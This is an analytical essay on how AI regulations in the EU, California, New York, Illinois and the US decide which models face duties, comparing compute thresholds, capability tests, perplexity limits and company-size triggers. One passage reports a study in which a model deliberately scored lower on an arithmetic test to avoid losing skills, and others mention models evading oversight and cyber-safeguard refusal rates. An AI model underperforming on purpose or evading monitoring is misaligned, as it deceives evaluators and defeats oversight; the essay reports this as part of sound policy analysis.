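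- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form outside a foundation model. A chatbot that repeats a textbook's account of how anthrax spreads therefore creates no catastrophic risk under it.

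The act's definition of catastrophic risk covers only frontier models, a term that depends on training compute. If a model below the compute threshold helped someone kill 1,000 people, the act would not count this as a catastrophic risk. Training compute determines which developers have duties, and the definition determines which harms they must look for.

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of casualties, so discrimination by a very widely used model could qualify.

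High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this level will change as models improve. The changing standard keeps the strictest duties on a few leading developers. It fits physical dangers less well, because a model that can help with a pathogen in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2028, when it may no longer be among the most advanced.

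### The thresholds in current law

| Law | Threshold | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | More than 10^23 FLOP, and the model generates language, or images or video from text | Suggests that a model is general-purpose | Not binding |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities | Applies since August 2025 |
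| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Makes a foundation model a "frontier model" | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same as California | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | From January 2027, with several main duties from 2028 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developers had to report to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |

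The EU's lower threshold helps companies decide whether they have a general-purpose AI model. According to the preamble to the AI Act, models with at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, should count if they were trained on a large amount of data. The Commission looked at eight models of roughly that size and found that training them took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It had first proposed a lower figure, based partly on models from universities and non-profit groups, but raised it after deciding that those models were unrepresentative.

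The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. The Commission gives the example of a speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP. It exceeds the threshold and generates text, but it isn't general-purpose because it can do only one narrow job. A weather prediction model trained with the same compute isn't general-purpose either, since it generates neither language nor images.

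The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities and therefore systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies allocate computing power before a large training run, the Commission expects them to estimate the total, and notify it if necessary, before the run begins. The provider's duties then include testing the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

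A provider can try to rebut the presumption, for example with benchmark results showing that its model is well behind the leading models. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Safety measures do not justify an exception, because the Commission considers the risk still present even when a provider controls it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having equivalent capabilities or impact.

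### OECD wording under the number

California's SB 53 sets its threshold through nested definitions. An "artificial intelligence model" is an "engineered or machine-based system" that can, among other things, "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". This wording adapts the OECD text but defines a model as a system, which blurs a distinction that other laws rely on. A "foundation model" is an AI model that its developer trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and made adaptable to many tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The heaviest duties apply only if the developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue.

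The OECD wording has no practical effect in SB 53, which would cover the same models without it. Nobody could plausibly argue that software trained on a broad data set with 10^26 operations doesn't infer. European lenders' dispute over whether regression counts as AI can't arise under this act.

New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 with a different test. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. The original text also covered some cheaper models that a developer had made from a frontier model by distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs.

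The governor and legislature then replaced most of the act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that the final version follows California on which models it covers. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) keeps the 10^26 compute threshold but replaces the spending test with California's revenue test. It also copies California's OECD-type definition word for word and no longer mentions distillation. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, which dates the signature to 27 March 2026, misleadingly describes a shift from a compute-based to a revenue-based threshold.

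Illinois followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The act adds yearly independent audits from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the act's definition of catastrophic risk virtually identical to those in the other two states' laws.

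The Illinois act takes its definition of "artificial intelligence" from the state's *Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act*, a law about computer-made copies of people. That law repeats the first sentence of the OECD's 2023 definition almost exactly. The Illinois act's definition of a foundation model uses the phrase "artificial intelligence model", which the act never defines. The omission probably does no harm, for the same reason that the OECD wording has no practical effect in California.

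### Estimating training compute

The Commission's guidelines give a short formula for large language models of a common type:

training compute ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, on which the developer trains the model, counting repeats. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. The computer first runs the model forwards to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. It then runs backwards through the model to work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four.

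A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

These figures are close to those Meta published in 2024 for its largest Llama 3.1 model. The result is 3.6 times the EU's threshold but only about a third of California's. To pass 10^26, the developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens, or use 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP on further training.

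In the second method, a developer estimates compute from hardware use, multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission's example uses Nvidia's H100 chip, with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, and assumes 50% use. At that rate, 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 20 million chip-hours, or 53 days on 16,000 chips. An outsider who knows roughly how many chips a company ran, and for how long, can check its claimed compute.

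The formula works as written only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of them at a time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. Its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if P counts only the parameters in use. Someone who put in all 671 billion would get 6 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that the model was far above the EU's line.

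The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure, so a provider could in good faith report 9 × 10^24 for a model that took 1.15 × 10^25.

### The case for counting compute

Heim and Koessler (2024) make the main academic case for this measure in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that training compute tracks a model's abilities and likely risks, that developers can measure it easily and know it in advance, and that outsiders can check it. They recommend using it as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and choosing safety measures based on later tests.

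The link between compute and ability rests on experiments showing that language models' prediction errors fall smoothly as developers add parameters, data and compute together. Compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of data into one figure. In the Commission's sample of small models, one with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, while one with 3.8 billion took 7.5 × 10^22, because the smaller model was trained on far more data. A threshold based on parameters alone would have ranked the larger model higher.

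Compute also separates dangerous models from ordinary software by a wide margin. The regression in Poretschkin and Naeven's analyst-binned credit scorecard has six variables and about 105,000 training records, so even a thousand passes through those records would need only a few billion operations. The EU's lowest threshold, 10^23 operations, is tens of trillions of times higher. A lender would not need a lawyer to tell which side of it a scorecard was on, whereas lawyers have been working out what "infers" means since 2024.

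Compute also tracks spending. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, 10^26 operations cost about $112 million, so few small firms will cross that threshold by accident. Cavello and colleagues describe the EU's threshold as part of an approach meant to capture specific major companies, and compare it with the EU's Digital Services Act, which identifies the largest online platforms by a threshold of 45 million monthly users. An analysis for the California State Assembly similarly describes SB 53 as aimed at developers who use an "extraordinarily high amount of compute power".

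A developer knows its compute budget before training starts, so duties tied to a compute threshold can begin early. SB 53 treats a company as a frontier developer once it starts training a model for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. A test of the finished model's abilities comes later, when somebody may already have copied or misused it.

### Where the count misses

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds are likely to fail. The Commission concedes part of this when it calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Several developments weaken the link between compute and risk.

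Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that, for language models, this compute had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that pace continued, performance that took 10^26 operations in one year would take 10^25 a little over two years later. California's threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was written to cover. It would still cover the leading developers, who use the better algorithms with the most compute, but not the developers behind them, whose models may have reached a dangerous level by then.

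Through distillation, a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one and keep much of the large model's ability. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer must count the compute the large model uses to generate private training text, including text the developer discards, but not the compute used to train the large model.

Suppose a company owns the 400-billion-parameter model in the example above and uses it to generate 5 trillion tokens. This takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, because generating text requires only the forward run. The company then trains a 20-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens, including those 5 trillion, which takes another 3.6 × 10^24. The total is 7.6 × 10^24, so the small model is below the EU's line, although its abilities come partly from a model well above it. If the company kept only one in four of the tokens it generated, it would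 have to generate 20 trillion to keep 5 trillion. The total would then be about 2 × 10^25, and the small model would cross the line. SB 53 doesn't mention distillation, and a model trained from scratch on another model's outputs seems to count as new.

After the first training run, developers now often use reinforcement learning, in which they let a model attempt many problems and adjust it to favour whatever worked. SB 53 expressly counts the compute this uses, and the Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to a model's abilities, but the simple formula leaves reinforcement learning out. The bigger difficulty is that a modest amount of reinforcement learning can have a large effect. DeepSeek built R1 by applying it to DeepSeek-V3, whose first training run had used about a third as much compute as the EU's threshold. In January 2025, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then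 a leading model, on several mathematics and programming tests.

Continued training also makes it harder to predict whether a model will cross a threshold. The Commission therefore treats everything a provider does to a model after its first large training run begins as work on the same model, and it tells providers below the threshold to keep counting compute.

The rules are more lenient when another company trained the original model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. In California, a start-up that fine-tunes an open model is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. The Illinois act leaves out the wording about the start-up's own use, so it is less clear whether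 such a start-up would be a frontier developer there.

The compute used for inference, in the engineering sense of running a finished model, also affects what the model can do. In December 2024 the organisers of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model at two settings. It scored 75.7% at the lower one and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much compute. The training compute was the same in both cases, and no legal threshold counts the compute used to run the model. The thresholds also leave out software that lets a model search the web or run laboratory equipment, which Sun and colleagues treat as part of the system rather than the model.

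A model trained only on DNA or protein sequences needs far less compute than one trained on most of the written internet. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, objecting that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, or more so. A year later he signed SB 53, which has its own threshold of 10^26 operations. The law includes a legislative finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

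Hooker is right that a fixed number will become a worse measure of danger over time. But most of her objections are weaker against a threshold that only starts an examination than against one that settles which models are safe. Heim and Koessler propose the first kind. SB 53 comes closer to the second, because a developer whose models all fall below 10^26 operations has no duties under it. The act encourages reports of serious incidents with smaller foundation models, but only from companies that are already frontier developers because of another model.

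### How many models cross each line

Fixed thresholds catch more models every year because developers keep using more compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have passed 10^26. Its central forecast for a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, is that it would catch only 14 to 16 new models a year.

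Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025. From then on, developers would have to add fewer than two models a month to reach the low end of the forecast, and between six and seven a month to reach the high end. Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026 (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*) that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months, which suggests a pace nearer the high end.

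He also reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. The Commission can change the number without new legislation. The July 2026 amendments to the Act don't appear to have changed the threshold.

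An outdated threshold does less damage in the EU than elsewhere because providers can rebut the presumption. As the threshold ages, more of the models above it will be plainly behind the leaders, which makes rebuttal easier. But each rebuttal takes time for the provider and for the small office that has to read it. Raising the threshold would save that work, but the presumption would then no longer cover some models that have become unremarkable and may still be dangerous.

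Counts of models above 10^26 are less reliable, because the leading American developers have mostly stopped publishing training figures. Hooker noted in 2024 that no released model had reached the threshold in Executive Order 14110. Epoch AI has since estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, reached it.

California's law will only partly fill the gap. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, covering its release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. The report doesn't have to include training compute. Outsiders can tell from it that the developer considers its model to be above the threshold, but not how far above, and a developer that wrongly considers its model to be below publishes no report. Outsiders therefore have to estimate compute from chips and electricity use, even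 though verification by outsiders is one of the act's criteria for a good threshold. In the EU, providers must give the Commission their estimate of training compute to two significant figures and explain how they made it.

### The internal frontier model and the small biology model

SB 53 covers a frontier model as soon as training begins, whether or not it is released, if its developer plans to use more than 10^26 operations to train it. A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of the model, including the risk that the model circumvents oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk. It must also report serious incidents, such as theft of the model that leads to death or injury.

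If an employee used the model to look for security flaws in a hospital's network, the developer's framework should already have covered that danger. But the act doesn't let the state forbid that use. The public report is due only when the developer makes the model available to others.

The EU's position is less clear, because its duties fall on providers that place a model on the market. The Commission's FAQ says that a company also does this when it uses a model for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that in-house use is out of scope. A model that screens every message to a company's public chatbot would probably count as essential, but one that only helps researchers design the next model probably wouldn't,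 even though it might be more capable and do more damage if stolen.

No threshold now in force covers the small biology model. It generates sequences and, like the Commission's weather model, neither language nor pictures, so under EU law it isn't a general-purpose model and the Commission can't designate it as a systemic risk. The laws in California, New York and Illinois don't cover it either, because a model trained only on biological data is hardly a foundation model and because its compute is far below 10^26.

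Only Executive Order 14110 set a compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, at 10^23 operations. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale trained in 2024 with about 10^24 operations, would have exceeded it, and the company would have had to report to the government. But 10^23 operations cost only about $112,000 at $2 a chip-hour. A cheaper model could stay below the threshold and still be dangerous, and a threshold low enough to cover it would also cover many laboratories working on vaccines and enzymes. Compute is a poor way to tell which of them has built a model that could help make a pathogen, since that depends largely on the sequences used for training.

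## Capability tests and company size as triggers

A capability threshold bases legal duties on what a model can do, regardless of what its developer spent on training it. In principle, it could exempt a vaccine laboratory's harmless model while covering one that cost the same to train but helps people make a pathogen. However, measuring what a model can do is much harder than counting the operations used to train it.

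### What drafters have to decide

To write a capability threshold, drafters must name a dangerous ability, choose a test for it, set a pass mark, and decide who runs the test and when. Suppose the ability is breaking into a defended company network without human help. The test could use a simulated network, and the pass mark could be success in half the attempts. A government institute could run the test a month before release. Each choice affects which models the law covers. For example, if the testers stop every attempt after ten hours, a model that needs fifteen will fail and its developer will have no duties.

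The EU's AI Act already uses ability as its formal test for systemic risk, since the compute threshold only creates a presumption. The Commission can assess high-impact capabilities with benchmarks and other technical tools, and it can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what it must take into account:

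- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or the cost, time or energy of training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmark results, autonomy, and the tools the model can use
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

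Most of the criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act measure a model's size or popularity. The annex sets no threshold for any capability and doesn't weight the criteria, so a provider can't predict whether the Commission will designate its model as posing systemic risk. This flexibility lets the Commission designate a model that is small but unexpectedly capable. After a designation, the provider must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment.

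### Thresholds that developers write

Companies have written more specific capability thresholds than legislators have. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases a model at High, and for a model at Critical it also needs them during development, so the requirement covers models that never leave the company.

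California's SB 53 gives such policies some legal force. It requires large developers to write a safety framework explaining how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic abilities, and the state can seek up to $1 million each time a developer fails to follow its framework. Developers choose their own thresholds, though, and may change them if they publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A company that sets a high or vague threshold therefore has less to comply with than a cautious competitor.

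Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which either observed or expected progress can meet. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and not on what it had observed from current ones. Counting expected progress allows precautions to begin before research speeds up rather than after. This works in a voluntary policy if the company wants to be careful. In a statute, the company with the most modest forecasts would have the fewest duties, and a regulator would find it hard to prove that the company had expected more.

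### The US framework

The executive order of June 2026 also selects models by ability, using the National Security Agency's classified cyber tests. It provides for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to the models up to 30 days before release. Just Security, a law and policy site, points out that the order creates no mandatory licensing, and that the administration could not lawfully have required licenses without a statute authorizing it.

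The Trump administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI ...* that outsiders do not know, among other things, which models the framework covers.

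It makes sense to keep test questions secret, because developers could train their models on them. This reason doesn't apply to the ability being tested or the pass mark. If those are both secret, a developer can't check its own model or contest the result, and nobody outside the government can tell whether it treats similar models alike.

The administration's actions have also gone beyond the order. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that the White House imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models before the order took effect, then pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the export controls as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".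 That seems fair, since no published test result explains why these models in particular were restricted.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that any such checkpoint will become a political tool. It prefers a proposal from the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that developers agree to give the Commerce Department's AI testing centre access to models with "materially new capabilities" a few weeks before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the centre test models since 2024, so this would need no new law. But each developer would judge for itself whether a capability was materially new.

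### A jump in hacking ability

The clearest recent evidence that an ability can change quickly between model generations comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier, small and weakly defended simulation. AISI gave the new simulation, Zero Energy, stronger security and did not deliberately leave a way in.

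| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Its chief executive said they had expected it to last "a lot longer".

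AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The missing defenders and the error make the result a weaker guide to attacks on real companies. Testing without safeguards is still right for a legal trigger, because a thief who copied the model could try to remove them. Safeguards are also imperfect. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in its tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

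The change between models is less abrupt on a different test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security evaluation company Irregular, includes a set of challenges on real software and hardware. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite. A law that applied to models that solve at least one Elite challenge would cover neither model, while one based on Zero Energy would cover only the newer model. GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels people give to tasks are an unreliable guide to how difficult those tasks are for a model.

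AISI said its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical for cyber ability. This outside check of OpenAI's judgement against OpenAI's own threshold is about as close as anyone has come to the kind of test a statute would need.

### What novices managed in a laboratory

Biology is harder to test because the danger depends on what people can do with a model's advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in mid-2025, 77 could use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone in a real laboratory, without instructions, on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

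Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference well within chance (P = 0.759). The group with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

If a law applied once a model doubled a novice's chance of success, the trial could not show whether the models had met that threshold, because the interval includes both no benefit and a doubling. By the usual formula, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. Few governments would pay for this with every new model. The results would also come late, since the paper on the mid-2025 models appeared in February 2026.

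Computer-based tests are faster and can give the opposite result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and did coding tasks with or without AI models. AI help raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high. The only benchmark that showed no gain was a long-form virology exercise, where the group without AI scored 0.582 and the group with AI scored 0.534.

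The two studies are compatible, because a model can answer a question correctly and a beginner who uses it can still end up with contaminated cells. Participants in the laboratory trial, with or without AI, rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A written test in law would therefore trigger duties early and sometimes needlessly, while a laboratory test would trigger them late. For a danger on the scale of a pandemic, triggering duties too early seems the better error, provided that the first duty is only to test further.

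### Late results, weak tests and self-grading

A developer can test a finished model only after training, when someone could already have stolen it. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, OpenAI released the model within days, and AISI published its results on 1 December. Testing at intervals during training would help, although a model's abilities can still grow in the last stage. A law could also require precautions whenever the previous model came close to the threshold.

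Weak testing makes models look safer than they are, because a failure under poor conditions is little evidence of what a determined attacker could do. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, GPT-6 Astra would have failed at least half of them, because its median time was 42.6 hours. Participants in Hong and colleagues' study had trouble getting accurate genetic sequences from the models, and a more skilled user might have done better. Testers therefore need to give a model good tools, plenty of running time and expert prompting, and a law should require them to.

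A model may also perform badly on purpose. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), the evaluation group Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test along with documents saying that a high score would lead to the removal of its arithmetic skills. The model deliberately scored lower. Testers can look for this by comparing results across differently worded tests, but a pass mark is reliable only if the model is trying to score well.

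The developer usually runs the capability tests or chooses who does, and it gains from a low score. Outside testers reduce this conflict of interest only if they get enough access and time, and if the developer can't choose a more lenient tester after a bad result. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models asks providers to use independent outside evaluators for systemic risks, with exceptions, such as when a provider can't find a qualified one.

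### Predicting text as a yardstick

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a measure that doesn't depend on choosing a dangerous task. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers calculate it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text:

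L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ  and  perplexity = e^L

N is the number of tokens in the test text, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. L is the loss, also called log-perplexity, and lower values are better. If a model gave the two tokens of a very short text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, L would be about 1.39 and the perplexity 4, meaning the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

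Under the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed level. These commitments would be voluntary, but a legislature could use the same limits as triggers.

Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it reflects gains from more efficient training methods, which lower a model's loss but don't show up in a compute count. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of the evaluation organisation METR, speaking personally, who considers perplexity much better than compute alone because so much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently.

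Comparing companies is difficult, though. Mowshowitz notes that developers divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, and both affect the score. A regulator could correct for the tokens by measuring loss per character, but differences in training data are harder to correct for. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* that OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code. Other companies can't train on that code, but they also can't use it to test their models. A public body would have to keep a text private and run every developer's model on it. Even then, a model trained mostly on code would have an advantage if the text were code.

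Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called the measure an excellent research tool, but identified three drawbacks in using it as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains these drawbacks with figures.

Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on the combined capability measure Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is less capable, scoring 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. Developers could also get around a limit on loss, since some changes to training raise the measured loss without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining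 would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour.

Mowshowitz had found the same gap in OpenAI's chart, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. A legal limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have missed most of what OpenAI's models gained in that time. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

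In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability scores at a constant perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies' models, which he considers far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

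Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures relate more directly to the dangers than loss does, but they bring back the problems of choosing a test and trusting the tester. Perplexity is probably most useful as an early warning, because a developer knows it before reinforcement learning begins.

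### Regulating the company

A law can also apply to companies without measuring their models. In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that rules for the most advanced AI should focus on the large businesses that develop it. They suggest triggers such as a company's spending on AI research and development.

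The case for regulating by company size rests partly on the weaknesses of compute thresholds. When ability comes from reinforcement learning, running time and many successive versions, a company is a more stable unit for a law than a single training run. Many of the dangers also come from how a developer behaves across all its work, such as how it protects its research secrets and what it lets unreleased models do. Financial regulators similarly supervise a bank as well as its individual products. Small firms and university laboratories would have no duties, and the regulated companies would know in advance that they were covered.

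SB 53 takes a small step toward regulating by company size with its $500 million revenue test. The test counts affiliates' revenue, so a large company can't avoid it by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales. Revenue is easy to verify, but a company can build a dangerous model before it earns much. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by a former OpenAI chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. If such a company trained a frontier model, SB 53 would require it to publish basic information about any model it released and to report serious incidents, but not to write a safety framework. A test based on research spending would be more likely to cover it.

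The main objection to company-size triggers is that small and foreign developers escape them. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. A state could write its law to cover DeepSeek, but it would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets there, and it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Foreign developers are also a problem for compute and capability thresholds, but the problem of small developers is specific to company-size triggers, because distillation and better algorithms let them repeat at low cost what a large company did a year or two before.

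The best answer to this objection is that the richest companies will usually reach a dangerous ability first. Supervising them gives a government time to understand the danger and prepare defences, such as fixing software flaws, before developers with less money catch up. This answer is weaker if the lead lasts only months, and it doesn't work for specialised models that these companies never build.

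### Compute first, tests second

Under a law based on Heim and Koessler's proposal to use compute as a first filter, developers would need to get any model above a compute threshold tested. Only developers whose models show a dangerous ability would have the heavier duties. Regulators would then put little effort into ordinary models and wouldn't treat high compute as proof of danger.

No law in force quite uses a compute threshold to trigger capability tests and then the test results to trigger the full duties. In the EU, a model that exceeds the compute threshold is subject to the full duties at once, though its provider can use evidence of weak capabilities to get out of them. California requires large developers to test models that exceed its compute threshold, but lets them choose which capability thresholds count.

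The second step can't correct a mistake in the first, because nobody tests a model that the filter has missed. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that rules based on the scale of pretraining would work less well as companies turned to other methods, such as letting models reason for longer when they answer. Stronger evidence came in December 2026 from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. According to the Chinese technology publication 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026), he said that most Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run, in many cases far less. These included models that advanced the frontier.

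His figures may not use California's method of counting, which adds the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the first training run. But if the totals under that method are also below the threshold, SB 53's definition of a frontier model does not cover some of the most capable models in the world. The usual defence of a fixed threshold, that the leading developers will always be above it, would then be wrong.

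A lower first threshold is affordable if the only immediate duty is to allow a test. Twelve runs of Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price cost about $2,000. Running them on all 306 models that Kumar and Manning's highest forecast puts above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 would cost about $620,000, plus staff time. Building new tests as models outgrow the old ones is the expensive part. Laboratory trials like Hong and colleagues' cost far more per model, so they make sense only for models that have already done well on cheaper biology tests.

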